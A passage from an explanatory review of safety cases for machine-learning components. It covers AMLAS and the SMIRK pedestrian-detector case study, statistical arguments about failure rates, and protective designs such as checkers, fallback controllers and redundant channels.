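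The pedestrian detector alone produced too many false positives. Adding the anomaly detector cut them from 330 to 23 within 80 metres and eliminated all false detections of simple shapes. Most of the remaining false positives were distant children whom the network had found but located poorly, so braking would have been correct. However, the anomaly detector also rejected real people, which raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

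Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but their figures cast doubt on two of them. The written requirement for five-image sequences allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, but the tests used a looser limit. The combined system had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it does not meet the written requirement.

The other doubt concerns the construction worker, the only adult male in the verification data. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses that the anomaly detector caused, all of them within 50 metres. If he appears in about a third of the images at that range, as the design of the data suggests, SMIRK misses him in roughly 8% of them. This is over the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group,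 but not for the worker. A filter that rejects unfamiliar objects will tend to reject unfamiliar people too, and his clothes may have looked too unlike those of the three figures in the development data.

The design of SMIRK could make such errors worse. Once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it in every later image, so a single mistake can prevent braking. This did not happen in tests of the whole system. The team selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, including the four with the construction worker. It also ignored the simple shapes in all 13 scenarios with them, and passed again when the team varied the numerical values in each scenario by up to 10%.

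In two of the 25 scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and SMIRK barely slowed it before the collision. The team counted both tests as passes because the requirement was to brake, and SMIRK did so as soon as the radar gave the signal. This is reasonable in a safety case for the pedestrian detector, but a safety case for the car would have to explain why those collisions were acceptable.

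Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their case. They did not systematically analyse how it would apply to a real vehicle, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most. Almost nothing in the simulated scenes varied except the clouds, so the model had few chances to learn what is not a pedestrian. Every human figure had the same radar signature and every shape had a simpler one, which may have affected the system tests. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects within 10 metres. The pedestrian detector found only 84% of people who were partly outside the image, and the anomaly detector reduced this to 78%. They also excluded deliberate attacks.

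### What users found hard

SMIRK has a small operating domain, but its safety case was still large, with 34 documents, data sets and other items. Borg and colleagues took a long time to agree on what their test results meant. In their scoring, a box drawn around part of a pedestrian can count as a false positive, even though the car should brake. They recommend training everyone on the project in these measures. They found that choosing the best model meant deciding which errors mattered most, and they preferred a simple score because assessors could understand it.

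Borg and colleagues also faced legal and practical problems. Their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most records of who had contributed what. An assessor would normally want to know who was responsible for a piece of evidence, and the team accepts that this removal weakened its work. It also struggled to find anyone to store its 185 gigabytes of data once the project ended.

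Medical users had more trouble at the start of the process. Paterson and colleagues describe an application of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Scoping and requirements were hardest because both the illness and the setting are complex and uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together and work out how a recommendation could contribute to it.

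Another study applied AMLAS in full to a wildfire alert system, but Hawkins led both that study and the original guidance. SMIRK is better evidence that outsiders can follow the method, though its team invited the York group to give a workshop. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating AMLAS through further case studies.

### Extensions to other kinds of AI

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, so developers do not collect all of its data in advance. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to such systems as AMLAS-RL, using the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to reach a destination. The adaptation makes the data and learning stages harder to separate, because the reward that developers design at the learning stage affects which situations the vehicle explores and therefore what data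 it learns from. Engineers who changed the reward would have to reopen their argument about the data. The example is small, and a planned follow-up will use a physical robot.

Another extension concerns reliability, meaning how often a component fails. Paterson and colleagues describe a safety case template by Dong and colleagues that combines a systematic search for hazards with fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures lead to a larger one. Engineers use the template to derive failure probabilities for the learned component, and could use these to fill in the numerical requirements that AMLAS leaves blank. However, Paterson and colleagues object that the template gives no guidance on connecting the safety case to model development.

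AMLAS covers only the learned component. In 2025, York researchers published the BIG Argument, which covers an AI system as a whole. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the technical and social parts of the argument, and a grounded one keeps to established safety practice, including attention to context. AMLAS is one part of this larger argument. The BIG Argument also covers systems built on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. York researchers have separately criticised the safety cases written for those models.

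Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into driving actions, are a harder test for the York approach. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops argument patterns for them using SimLingo, one such model. It treats AMLAS, the BIG Argument and SMIRK as earlier work, but finds existing approaches difficult to apply to models that follow instructions. The SMIRK team could test the pedestrian detector separately from the brakes and set a limit on missed pedestrians. If a single model goes from images to steering, engineers may have no separate detector to set such a limit for. They must also consider hazards from the instructions themselves, such as a passenger telling the car to turn where it is unsafe.

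### Whether AMLAS is the only such method

A 2025 brochure from York describes AMLAS as the only methodology of its kind. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* instead calls it the "world's first". Paterson and colleagues also call it the first, meaning that they found no earlier method that applied across industries, covered the whole development of a learned component, and explained how to produce a safety case from it.

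By that definition, AMLAS has a good claim to be first. The strongest other candidate may be a 2020 safety case pattern mentioned by Borg and colleagues. Wozniak and colleagues built it into a wider approach to generating safety cases and demonstrated it on pedestrian detection. The pattern came out a year before the AMLAS guidance, though York researchers had also published early versions of their own patterns in 2020.

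The claim that AMLAS is the only method is much weaker, because ISO/PAS 8800 is an alternative for road vehicles and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) presents another for AI systems in general. Even if AMLAS were the only method, it would not be a standard methodology, because it does not supply the agreed evidence and acceptance criteria that one needs.

### How much evidence is enough

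An engineer can complete every AMLAS pattern and still not know whether the evidence is sufficient. For example, the pattern for the data stage includes the claim that the data is sufficient, but no rule for deciding how much data is enough. Borg and colleagues noticed this when they began work on SMIRK, and they describe AMLAS as high-level guidance whose details engineers must work out for each case.

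The York group holds that sufficiency has to be argued separately for every system. AMLAS does not set the acceptable level of risk, which Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking from the performance of an existing system, from safety standards, or from people who know the setting well. Their cancer screening example shows why they do not offer a single figure. A missed tumour matters less if a clinician independently checks every scan, so the same error rate could be acceptable in one hospital and dangerous in another.

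This is a good reason to leave a universal error rate out of the patterns, but a weaker reason to say so little about the amount of evidence. SMIRK's verification set has 208,884 images, but it contains only three human figures in one kind of weather, and many of the images are neighbouring frames from the same scene. For the claim that SMIRK recognises people whatever they look like, the useful sample size is closer to three than to 200,000. AMLAS could include a warning about this for engineers in any industry without prescribing an acceptable error rate. Paterson and colleagues themselves list two related open questions, which are how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the criteria for data.

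Without such guidance, engineers may borrow numbers from whatever sources they find. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93% detection requirement from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked it in a feasibility study and later in system tests, where the car braked every time, so the figure has some support. But while a feasibility study can establish that a detector can reach 93%, it cannot establish that a car that fails to detect a pedestrian in the other 7% of images is safe enough.

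## The view that the argument must rest on measured failure rates

Some researchers would calculate how much evidence is enough. A learned component will sometimes be wrong, so they think its safety case has to put an upper limit on its error rate in the conditions where people will use it. Once engineers have chosen an acceptable error rate and a confidence level, they can work out how many test cases they need.

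In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) want a limit on the failure rate of learned components, even though safety standards set none for ordinary software. Some faults are very likely to remain after training, and testers can estimate how often the inputs that trigger them will occur. To show that a component meets the limit, Kläs and colleagues rely on evidence from testing and operation. They don't count careful training as evidence because, although it may make a component safer, it doesn't reveal how many faults are left.

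### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that a new classifier misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent X-rays. This would have to be a much better classifier than the one that missed 12 of 400. If a classifier misses a fraction $p$ of urgent images, it has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of getting $n$ independent ones right in a row. The hospital needs enough images that an unacceptable classifier would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

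$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 this gives 2,995 images, and for 1 in 10,000 it gives 29,956. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a quick approximation. All of the test images have to be urgent, and only a tenth of the hospital's archive was, so the hospital would need to collect about 30,000 images for the first limit and about 300,000 for the second.

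The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit. The confidence level is also a choice. Kläs and colleagues use 99.99% in their example, which would raise the number of images required from 2,995 to about 9,200.

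The hospital needs more urgent images if it allows any misses. To keep 95% confidence in the 1-in-1,000 limit, it needs about 4,740 images to allow one miss and about 6,300 to allow two. It should decide how many to allow before it starts. If it plans for 3,000 images and continues to 4,740 only because it has seen a miss, a classifier exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

This arithmetic gives an assessor a better basis than personal judgement for comparing the two invented hospitals. A classifier that missed 5% of urgent images would miss 12 or fewer out of 400 only 3.6% of the time, so the first hospital's test supports its 95% pass mark with 95% confidence. With a thirteenth miss, the test would have fallen short of that confidence level. The second hospital tested on 500 images, of which about 50 would be urgent, so its test could support even its lower pass mark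 of 90% only if the classifier missed at most one urgent image.

### Where testing runs out

The lower the target failure rate, the more trials are needed. Aircraft designers commonly work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a design meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous running. Two papers from 1993, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, are the classic statements of this problem for software on which lives depend. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, some systems have to be so reliable that nobody could run them long enough to gain sufficient confidence from failure-free testing alone.

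Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death. To show that it is 20% safer, with some deaths occurring, they would need about 5 billion miles.

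A fleet of 1,000 cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would take five and a half years to drive 275 million miles. A large company can manage that, but only with cars already on public roads, so the evidence would come too late to justify putting them there. The company would probably also change the software many times during those years, and it is unclear how much the miles driven by one version count as evidence for the next. The X-ray targets are much easier to reach. Measured failure rates are most useful for claims of this size, where a mistake is serious but the system does not have to run for a billion hours without one.

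### Prior beliefs that an assessor can defend

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing starts, and might reasonably ask for fewer trials if the design is good. Bayesian statistics allows this by having the assessor start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But a complete prior needs a probability for every range of failure rates, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail, so many people choose a mathematically convenient curve instead. Zhao and colleagues consider this dangerous when a test produces few or no failures, because the conclusion then depends heavily on the curve.

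Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem by requiring only part of a prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) credits Peter Bishop and colleagues with introducing it in 2011. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with this belief, and the assessor uses whichever one gives the least favourable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that this result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

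In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the developers have an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, which is much stricter than the limit $p$ that they want to claim. The assessor has a confidence $\theta$, before road testing, that they have achieved the goal. If the test then produces no failures, the worst prior has only two points. All the belief that the system meets its goal sits exactly at the goal, which is the worst failure rate this belief permits. The remaining belief sits just above the claimed limit, where an unacceptable system is hardest to expose. After $n$ trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

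$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues set the goal that a car be 100 times safer than human drivers, and ask how many miles without a death would support the weaker claim that it is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

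The same formulas work for the X-ray classifier. In the table, the claim is a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 10,000. The assessor also has to state a floor, the lowest miss rate anyone could achieve, which here is 1 in a million.

| Method | Urgent images needed with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, no prior belief | 2,995 | 4,740 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% confident in the goal | 830 | 7,660 |
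| Conservative Bayesian, 10% confident in the goal | 5,710 | 12,060 |

An assessor who is less than about 56% confident at the start needs more images than the classical method requires, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. One miss removes the advantage of the strong belief because it changes the worst prior. That prior now places the belief in the goal at the floor, a failure rate of one in a million. A classifier that good would hardly ever miss an image in a test of this size, so the miss counts heavily against the goal. Raising the floor to 1 in 100,000 would cut the 7,660 images to about 5,400, so the assessor also has to be able to defend the choice of floor.

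Zhao and colleagues also point out that, with a belief of this form, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal. They add that no single prior is worst for every purpose. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit differs from the one that gives the highest average failure rate, and an assessor who uses the wrong one will get an optimistic answer but believe it is cautious.

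The method shows how much the result depends on the assessor's initial belief, but the assessor still has to justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify in the usual way. They would also look at how many similar systems, verified to the same standard, later turned out to have no dangerous faults. An X-ray classifier with no separate safety system and a short track record offers little evidence of either kind, so its assessor would struggle to justify an initial belief held with 90% confidence.

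### Weighting errors by how often they would occur

Counting test failures gives the correct failure rate only if the test cases occur in the same proportions as in real use. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) include those proportions, called the operational profile, in the calculation. Their safety case template uses fault trees to derive target failure probabilities for a learned component, and they provide a method for estimating whether a classifier meets them.

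They first cut the space of possible inputs into cells. Each cell has to be small enough that everything in it has the same correct label, which they think is possible because real images with different correct labels always seem to differ by some minimum amount. For each cell, they estimate how often inputs from it will occur in use, by smoothing over recorded data. They then feed the classifier random inputs from the cell and count its errors. The overall failure rate is

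$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i \, \lambda_i$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input comes from cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the classifier's error rate there. This is Pai's definition of failure probability with cells in place of single inputs. The number of cells explodes when the inputs are images, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers before they estimate the profile, and test only a sample of cells.

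The simplest demonstration uses points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier's error rate was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% when cells were weighted by how much of the data fell in them. The unweighted figure was too low because the errors lay near the boundary between the two classes, where most of the data also fell.

The weighted figure may also be too low, since the classifier got 1.8% wrong on an ordinary test set. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust to small changes. But they assume that their data represents the operational profile. If the test points came from the same source, the ordinary test error is an estimate of the failure rate in use, and it is more than three times theirs. One possible reason for the gap is how they treat cells that contain no data. They decide the correct label for such a cell by a vote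 among the classifier's own predictions, so if the classifier gets the whole cell wrong, they record no error there.

Their upper confidence limit also looks too low. They give 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, but their formula gives this only if the numbers they list as variances are really standard deviations. If the numbers are variances, the limit should be about 0.9%.

The main case study is a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment and must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Dong and colleagues traced how a misclassification could bring the robot too close to the equipment, and drew a fault tree that connects this hazard to the classifier's failure rate. They used their method to compare two versions of the classifier and found that adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, lowered the estimated failure rate.

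On a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, the same kind of training lowered the classifier's average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a classifier less reliable overall. An engineer who looked only at resistance to altered images would have missed the loss, which is a good argument for a measure that combines precision with resistance.

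The case study has no firm acceptance criterion. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the underwater robot with human divers and remote operators, but warn that there may be little data on human performance. They urge the industry to start collecting such data.

### Combining tests with evidence from operation

Kläs and colleagues use two acceptance criteria. One is a numerical target, which engineers might derive from the principle that a new technology should cause fewer accidents than the people it replaces. The other is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A detector that misses one stop sign in 200 could be the best anyone can build with reasonable effort and still be too dangerous to use. Another detector might easily meet a lenient target but have faults that its developers could remove with little effort. Good practice during training supports the claim that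 the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, but only measurements can support the claim that the detector meets the target.

For the numerical target, Kläs and colleagues combine several sources of error in one calculation. In their example, a detector must miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning, with 99.99% confidence. If nothing else could go wrong, a test on 100,000 images of stop signs would have to produce fewer than 149 misses. They then adjust this limit on misses step by step.

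| What the calculation takes into account | Upper limit on the miss rate that the test has to support |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| In 0.05% of uses, the car is outside the operating domain, and the detector always fails there | 0.15% |
| The detector recognises at least 30% of its own misses and warns the car | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning reveals about half of the cases outside the domain | 0.25% |
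| One test label in 1,000 is wrong | 0.15% |

This is more useful than a list of good practices because an engineer can see how much each measure helps. Cleaning up the labels, for example, would help more than the satellite check. It also shows which inputs are weaker. The detector is meant for German roads, and the 0.05% has to cover both cars that cross into France and new sign designs. Kläs and colleagues say that engineers can rarely derive this number from statistics alone and will have to ask experts.

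They recommend software that, like SMIRK's anomaly detector, checks whether an image looks unfamiliar, but they are reluctant to count its benefit in the calculation. Measuring how well it works would require a representative sample of everything outside the operating domain, which nobody can collect.

### Four objections

Burton's objection that nobody can fully know the operational profile for driving applies to every calculation of this kind. Dong and colleagues reply that engineers can estimate the profile from unlabelled live data and watch for sudden changes. Another answer is to report error rates separately for different kinds of case. The hospital's first classifier, which did worse on subtle cases, meets the 95% pass mark if subtle cases make up no more than about a fifth of the urgent images. The hospital does not have to predict the mix at a new clinic if it can count the subtle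 cases there and stop relying on the classifier when there are too many. It would want a margin for error, because its test included only 40 subtle images.

The formulas also assume that test cases are independent, and often they aren't. Salako and Zhao describe several reasons why failures cluster. A car may enter conditions it handles badly and stay in them for a while, or one failure may corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next. Suppose the hospital's 3,000 urgent images came from 1,000 patients with three images each, and the classifier got either all or none of each patient's images right. The hospital would have only 1,000 independent cases, enough to support a limit of 3 in 1,000.

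Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference so that an assessor can state some doubt about independence. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but that in some situations a perfect record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with a few failures. A plausible explanation is that a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, whereas a perfect record may be a long lucky streak.

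Wrong labels in the test data can do more damage than either of these problems. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a dangerous miss. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, their allowance for the stop-sign test drops from fewer than 149 misses to fewer than 64. Under the same assumption, that rate of label errors would use up the hospital's entire allowance of 1 in 1,000, and no number of test images would be enough. With one wrong label in 2,000, the hospital could still make its claim, but it would need about 6,000 urgent images without a miss. Radiologists disagree on difficult X-rays far more often than once in 2,000, and people who confirm predictions during use will make mistakes too. For strict targets, the hospital would do better to spend its money on checking labels than on collecting more images.

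Correct labels can be hard to obtain even in principle. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned move. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed without it. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened, usually in simulation, and their answer depends on the simulator. Salako and Muhammad leave this uncertainty out of their calculations.

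Their main concern is logs that record only whether the monitor was right or wrong, without separating needless stops from missed dangers. They show that an assessor can draw a dangerously optimistic conclusion from such a log, even when trying to use it cautiously. For the X-ray classifier, the equivalent would be a log that did not separate urgent images labelled routine from routine images labelled urgent.

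An average can also hide a dangerously high miss rate in a subgroup. Suppose the hospital tests 3,000 urgent images without a miss, and 30 of them show a rare condition. It can claim an overall miss rate below 1 in 1,000, but for the rare condition it can rule out only miss rates above about 1 in 10. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of ten conditions, it would need about 3,000 images of each.

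Burton suggests that a safety requirement can limit the average error rate, how errors are spread across kinds of input, and how many errors may occur in a row. Engineers still have to identify the right kinds of input. The SMIRK team checked children separately but did not think of the construction worker.

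## The view that the surrounding system should carry the argument

Testing sometimes shows that a learned component is not reliable enough. The hospital's first classifier missed 12 of 400 urgent X-rays, too many to support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000. Some engineers would instead build conventional parts around the classifier to limit the harm from its mistakes, and base the safety claim on those parts.

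Engineers in other industries already protect complicated systems this way. Nuclear plants have separate protection systems, and most financial exchanges have processes to prevent extreme price movements. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that learned components need similar protection. They hold that people who build or assess a critical system must understand almost completely how it works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it, and nobody understands a large neural network that well.

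Bloomfield and Rushby call this view the dependability perspective. Under the rival trustworthiness perspective, developers can justify some confidence in the component itself by analysing, testing or restricting it, as users of AMLAS and of failure-rate calculations do. They see merit in both perspectives but concentrate on protection provided by the surrounding system.

### Four designs

A checker examines each output before the system acts on it and can block it. For example, if a self-driving car's learned planner selects a lane change, the checker calculates where the car and nearby vehicles would be over the next few seconds, and blocks the change if any gap would become too small. The checker can be much simpler than the planner because it doesn't have to find a good route.

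After a veto, a conventional program called a fallback controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Bloomfield and colleagues include an "eyes closed" strategy for a car whose sensors have all failed, which could be as simple as slowing to a stop. The hospital's fallback is to return the queue to order of arrival.

With diverse redundant channels, two or more components do the same job in different ways, and another part of the system compares their answers. If there are three channels, the system can use the majority answer. If there are only two and they disagree, it has to give one priority or choose the more cautious answer.

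An out-of-domain monitor checks whether current conditions are still within the operating domain. A drone might carry a light sensor that hands control to the fallback when it gets too dark for the camera.

| Design | Claim it supports | Assumption behind the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | The system never acts on an output that breaks the safety rule | The rule covers every dangerous output, and the checker has correct information about the situation |
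| Fallback controller | Whenever it takes over, it brings the system to a safe state in time | A safe state exists, and the system can still reach it |
| Diverse redundant channels | The channels rarely make the same dangerous mistake together | Their failures are independent, or engineers know how strongly they are linked |
| Out-of-domain monitor | The system stops relying on the component outside its operating domain | The monitor recognises when conditions leave the domain, and the component is reliable enough inside it |

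The last assumption still requires showing that the learned component is reliable, though for a narrower range of conditions. The system's response to an alarm also matters. When SMIRK's anomaly detector wrongly rejected the construction worker, the error made the system less likely to brake. If SMIRK had treated unfamiliar objects as dangerous, the same error would have made it more likely to brake, but it would also have made more needless stops.

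### Where the checker gets its picture of the world

Bloomfield and Rushby also identify the most serious weakness in the position they defend. Any system that acts in the world needs a model of its surroundings to predict what its actions will do. For a simple controller, engineers can write the model as equations during design, and the controller reads the current state directly from its sensors. A self-driving car has to build its model as it drives. Learned networks find objects in data from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and other software then combines those objects into a map of the road and everyone on it.

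The planner uses this map to choose a move, and the checker simulates the move on the same map. Engineers can verify every line of the checker's code. But if the networks miss a cyclist, she is not on the map, and the checker will approve a turn across her path.

One remedy is to give the checker its own, much simpler way of perceiving its surroundings. Automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029, can use a radar and a conventional control program. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can provide strong assurance for such a system in a very narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. SMIRK also has a radar, but it brakes only if a neural network confirms the radar detection, so its safety still depends on learned perception.

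A simple emergency brake may stop the car for a harmless object, brake harder than necessary or cause a rear-end collision, and it does nothing about other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a layer between the planner and the emergency brake. In their example, the planner recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency brake would later stop the car sharply. The middle layer detects a possibly hazardous object early enough for the car to change lanes. This layer also uses machine learning, but the only claim made for it is that the emergency brake will be needed less often, so weaker evidence is acceptable.

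They also suggest several emergency systems for different conditions, with a selector, probably learned, that switches off the unsuitable ones. This is riskier because the selector could switch off the brake that the car needs. The conventional protection would then be gone, and the safety claim would again depend on a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby think that recognising the conditions is simple enough for the selector to be adequately assured. An experiment in TIGARS, the driverless-vehicle project, gives some reason for caution. Bloomfield and colleagues used one network to detect whether a radio-controlled car was on a straight or a corner, then passed control to a network trained for that part of the track. The combination did significantly better than a single network in initial tests, but the first network sometimes selected the wrong driving network.

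For the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to assure the car's main model of the world by using predictive processing, a theory of human perception. The car would use its model to predict what each sensor should report next, compare the prediction with the actual reading, and adjust the model to reduce future errors. A large error, such as one caused by an obstacle that appears without warning, would trigger slower, more deliberate reasoning.

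The comparison gives the car constant feedback on its model, but it cannot reveal an object that no sensor recognises. If every network had learned from data without wheelchairs, the model's prediction and the networks' output would both show an empty road even when a wheelchair was on it. Bloomfield and Rushby present no tests of the idea and call assured perception an important long-term challenge.

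### The Adelard templates

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates at Adelard for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One of them sets out a safety argument for a learned sensor with a monitor around it. The top claim is that the sensor and its monitor together have a required safety property, and it has three sub-claims:

- the sensor performs as required;
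- guards detect when the system may be about to leave its permitted limits;
- recovery functions then bring it back.

The guards and recovery functions in the example are conventional software, because they need more assurance than the sensor. A side claim justifies the step from claims about these three components to the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues say the structure is unremarkable and the difficulty is in the reasoning behind the side claim. For instance, if the guard and the sensor use the same camera, a dirty lens could disable both.

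Before writing the argument, engineers have to determine whether they can describe a region of operation that is safe, still useful, and easier to assure than the network. They also have to determine whether the guards can detect a departure from that region early enough for the recovery functions to work. Guards that react too readily will keep interrupting the system and may make it less safe.

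The template has three types of guard. An environment guard monitors the conditions, as the drone's light sensor does. A health guard checks for signs that the network is performing poorly. One method is to make many slightly altered copies of the input, mostly changing the features that most affect the answer, and count how often the network's answer changes, with frequent changes treated as a warning. However, the network may give an unfamiliar object the same wrong label every time, so this method cannot replace an environment guard.

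Developers can also train a network to output a confidence score with each answer, which helps detect unfamiliar conditions. The score is not a probability, so they have to find a suitable alarm threshold by testing, and repeat the tests whenever the network changes.

A behaviour guard checks outputs against fixed limits. It works less well on perception, because a wrong answer can easily be within the limits.

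Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops with defence staff and outside experts to find defeaters for these arguments. Participants suggested that a guard might be too slow, become outdated as the sensor changed, or perform poorly in the same situations as the sensor. Proposed answers to the last problem include separate computers, different types of input data, and a confidence calculation that allows for some dependence between the two.

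The templates also include sample claims, which Bloomfield and colleagues call rather speculative. In one example, a system that combined a neural network with satellite positioning and a map found every traffic light in its test. The sample claim is that the system correctly identifies 95% of the lights in one city, with 60% confidence. By the counting method in the previous section, a perfect score on 18 independent lights would support this claim, while 95% confidence would require 59. The map helps the detector, but someone has to keep it up to date, and the safety case needs a claim about that too.

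### A golf cart on rollers

TIGARS applied some of these ideas to a golf cart that its engineers converted into a driverless taxi for private land. A neural network recognises people and vehicles, while a lidar and a stereo camera each measure distance. Majority voting does not work with only two channels, so the engineers trusted the lidar more and used the stereo camera to check it. The lidar also covers the camera's blind spot and can override the other controls if something comes too close.

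Bloomfield and colleagues tested the cart early in its development, in a simulator and on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory, the network made the kind of error that the surrounding system is meant to contain. When they put a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart, the network often labelled the whole panel a bed, probably because of the blank space around the picture.

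The surrounding system also had problems. An object at a fixed, safe distance sometimes triggered a brake command, and after a single command the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped. The engineers proposed waiting for several brake commands in a row before braking, which should prevent some needless stops but would also delay necessary ones. The lidar sometimes missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or measured its distance poorly, so the testers moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it. Even then, according to the lidar's data, the cart should have stopped much earlier.

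The misread panel, the forced stops and the blind-spot failures did not occur in the simulator. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute them to the bought-in equipment behaving differently from how they had assumed it would. They had scaled down speeds and distances to fit the laboratory, so the results don't show how safe the cart would be outdoors. But an engineer who relies on conventional parts, such as a lidar, still has to verify those particular parts in the conditions where people will use them, even though the parts don't use machine learning.

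### How correlated failures weaken two channels

Redundancy works only if the channels do not fail together. In the North American blackout of 2003, backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. For learned components, the most likely cause of a shared failure is inputs that are difficult for both channels.

Suppose the hospital adds a second X-ray classifier from another supplier and moves an image forward if either classifier labels it urgent. Each misses 3% of urgent images. If the misses are independent, both classifiers will miss 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of urgent images, just within a limit of 1 in 1,000.

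In the earlier example, the first classifier missed 4 of 360 obvious cases and 8 of 40 subtle ones. Assume the second has the same error rates, and that the two fail independently within each group. Both then miss about 0.012% of obvious cases and 4% of subtle ones. Since subtle cases make up a tenth of urgent images, the combined miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.00012 + 0.1 \times 0.04 \approx 0.0041$$

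This is 0.41%, or about 1 in 240, which is more than four times the limit. The suppliers need not have shared any data or made the same design error, since the subtle cases were harder for both.

If $p$ is the miss rate of each channel and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the general formula is

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if the channels miss independently and 1 if they always miss together. In the hospital's case it is only about 0.11. The formula implies that a second channel can reduce misses by at most a factor of $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.1 the hospital could gain at most a factor of ten, however good the two classifiers are.

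Experiments with ordinary software suggest gains of about this size. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a NASA-funded experiment and a programming competition with thousands of entrants, in which adding a second, independently written program made failure 10 to 100 times less likely on average. For rare failures, this means the two programs' failures have a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.01. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones. It is difficult, however, to show that diversity helps in a particular case, and by how much.

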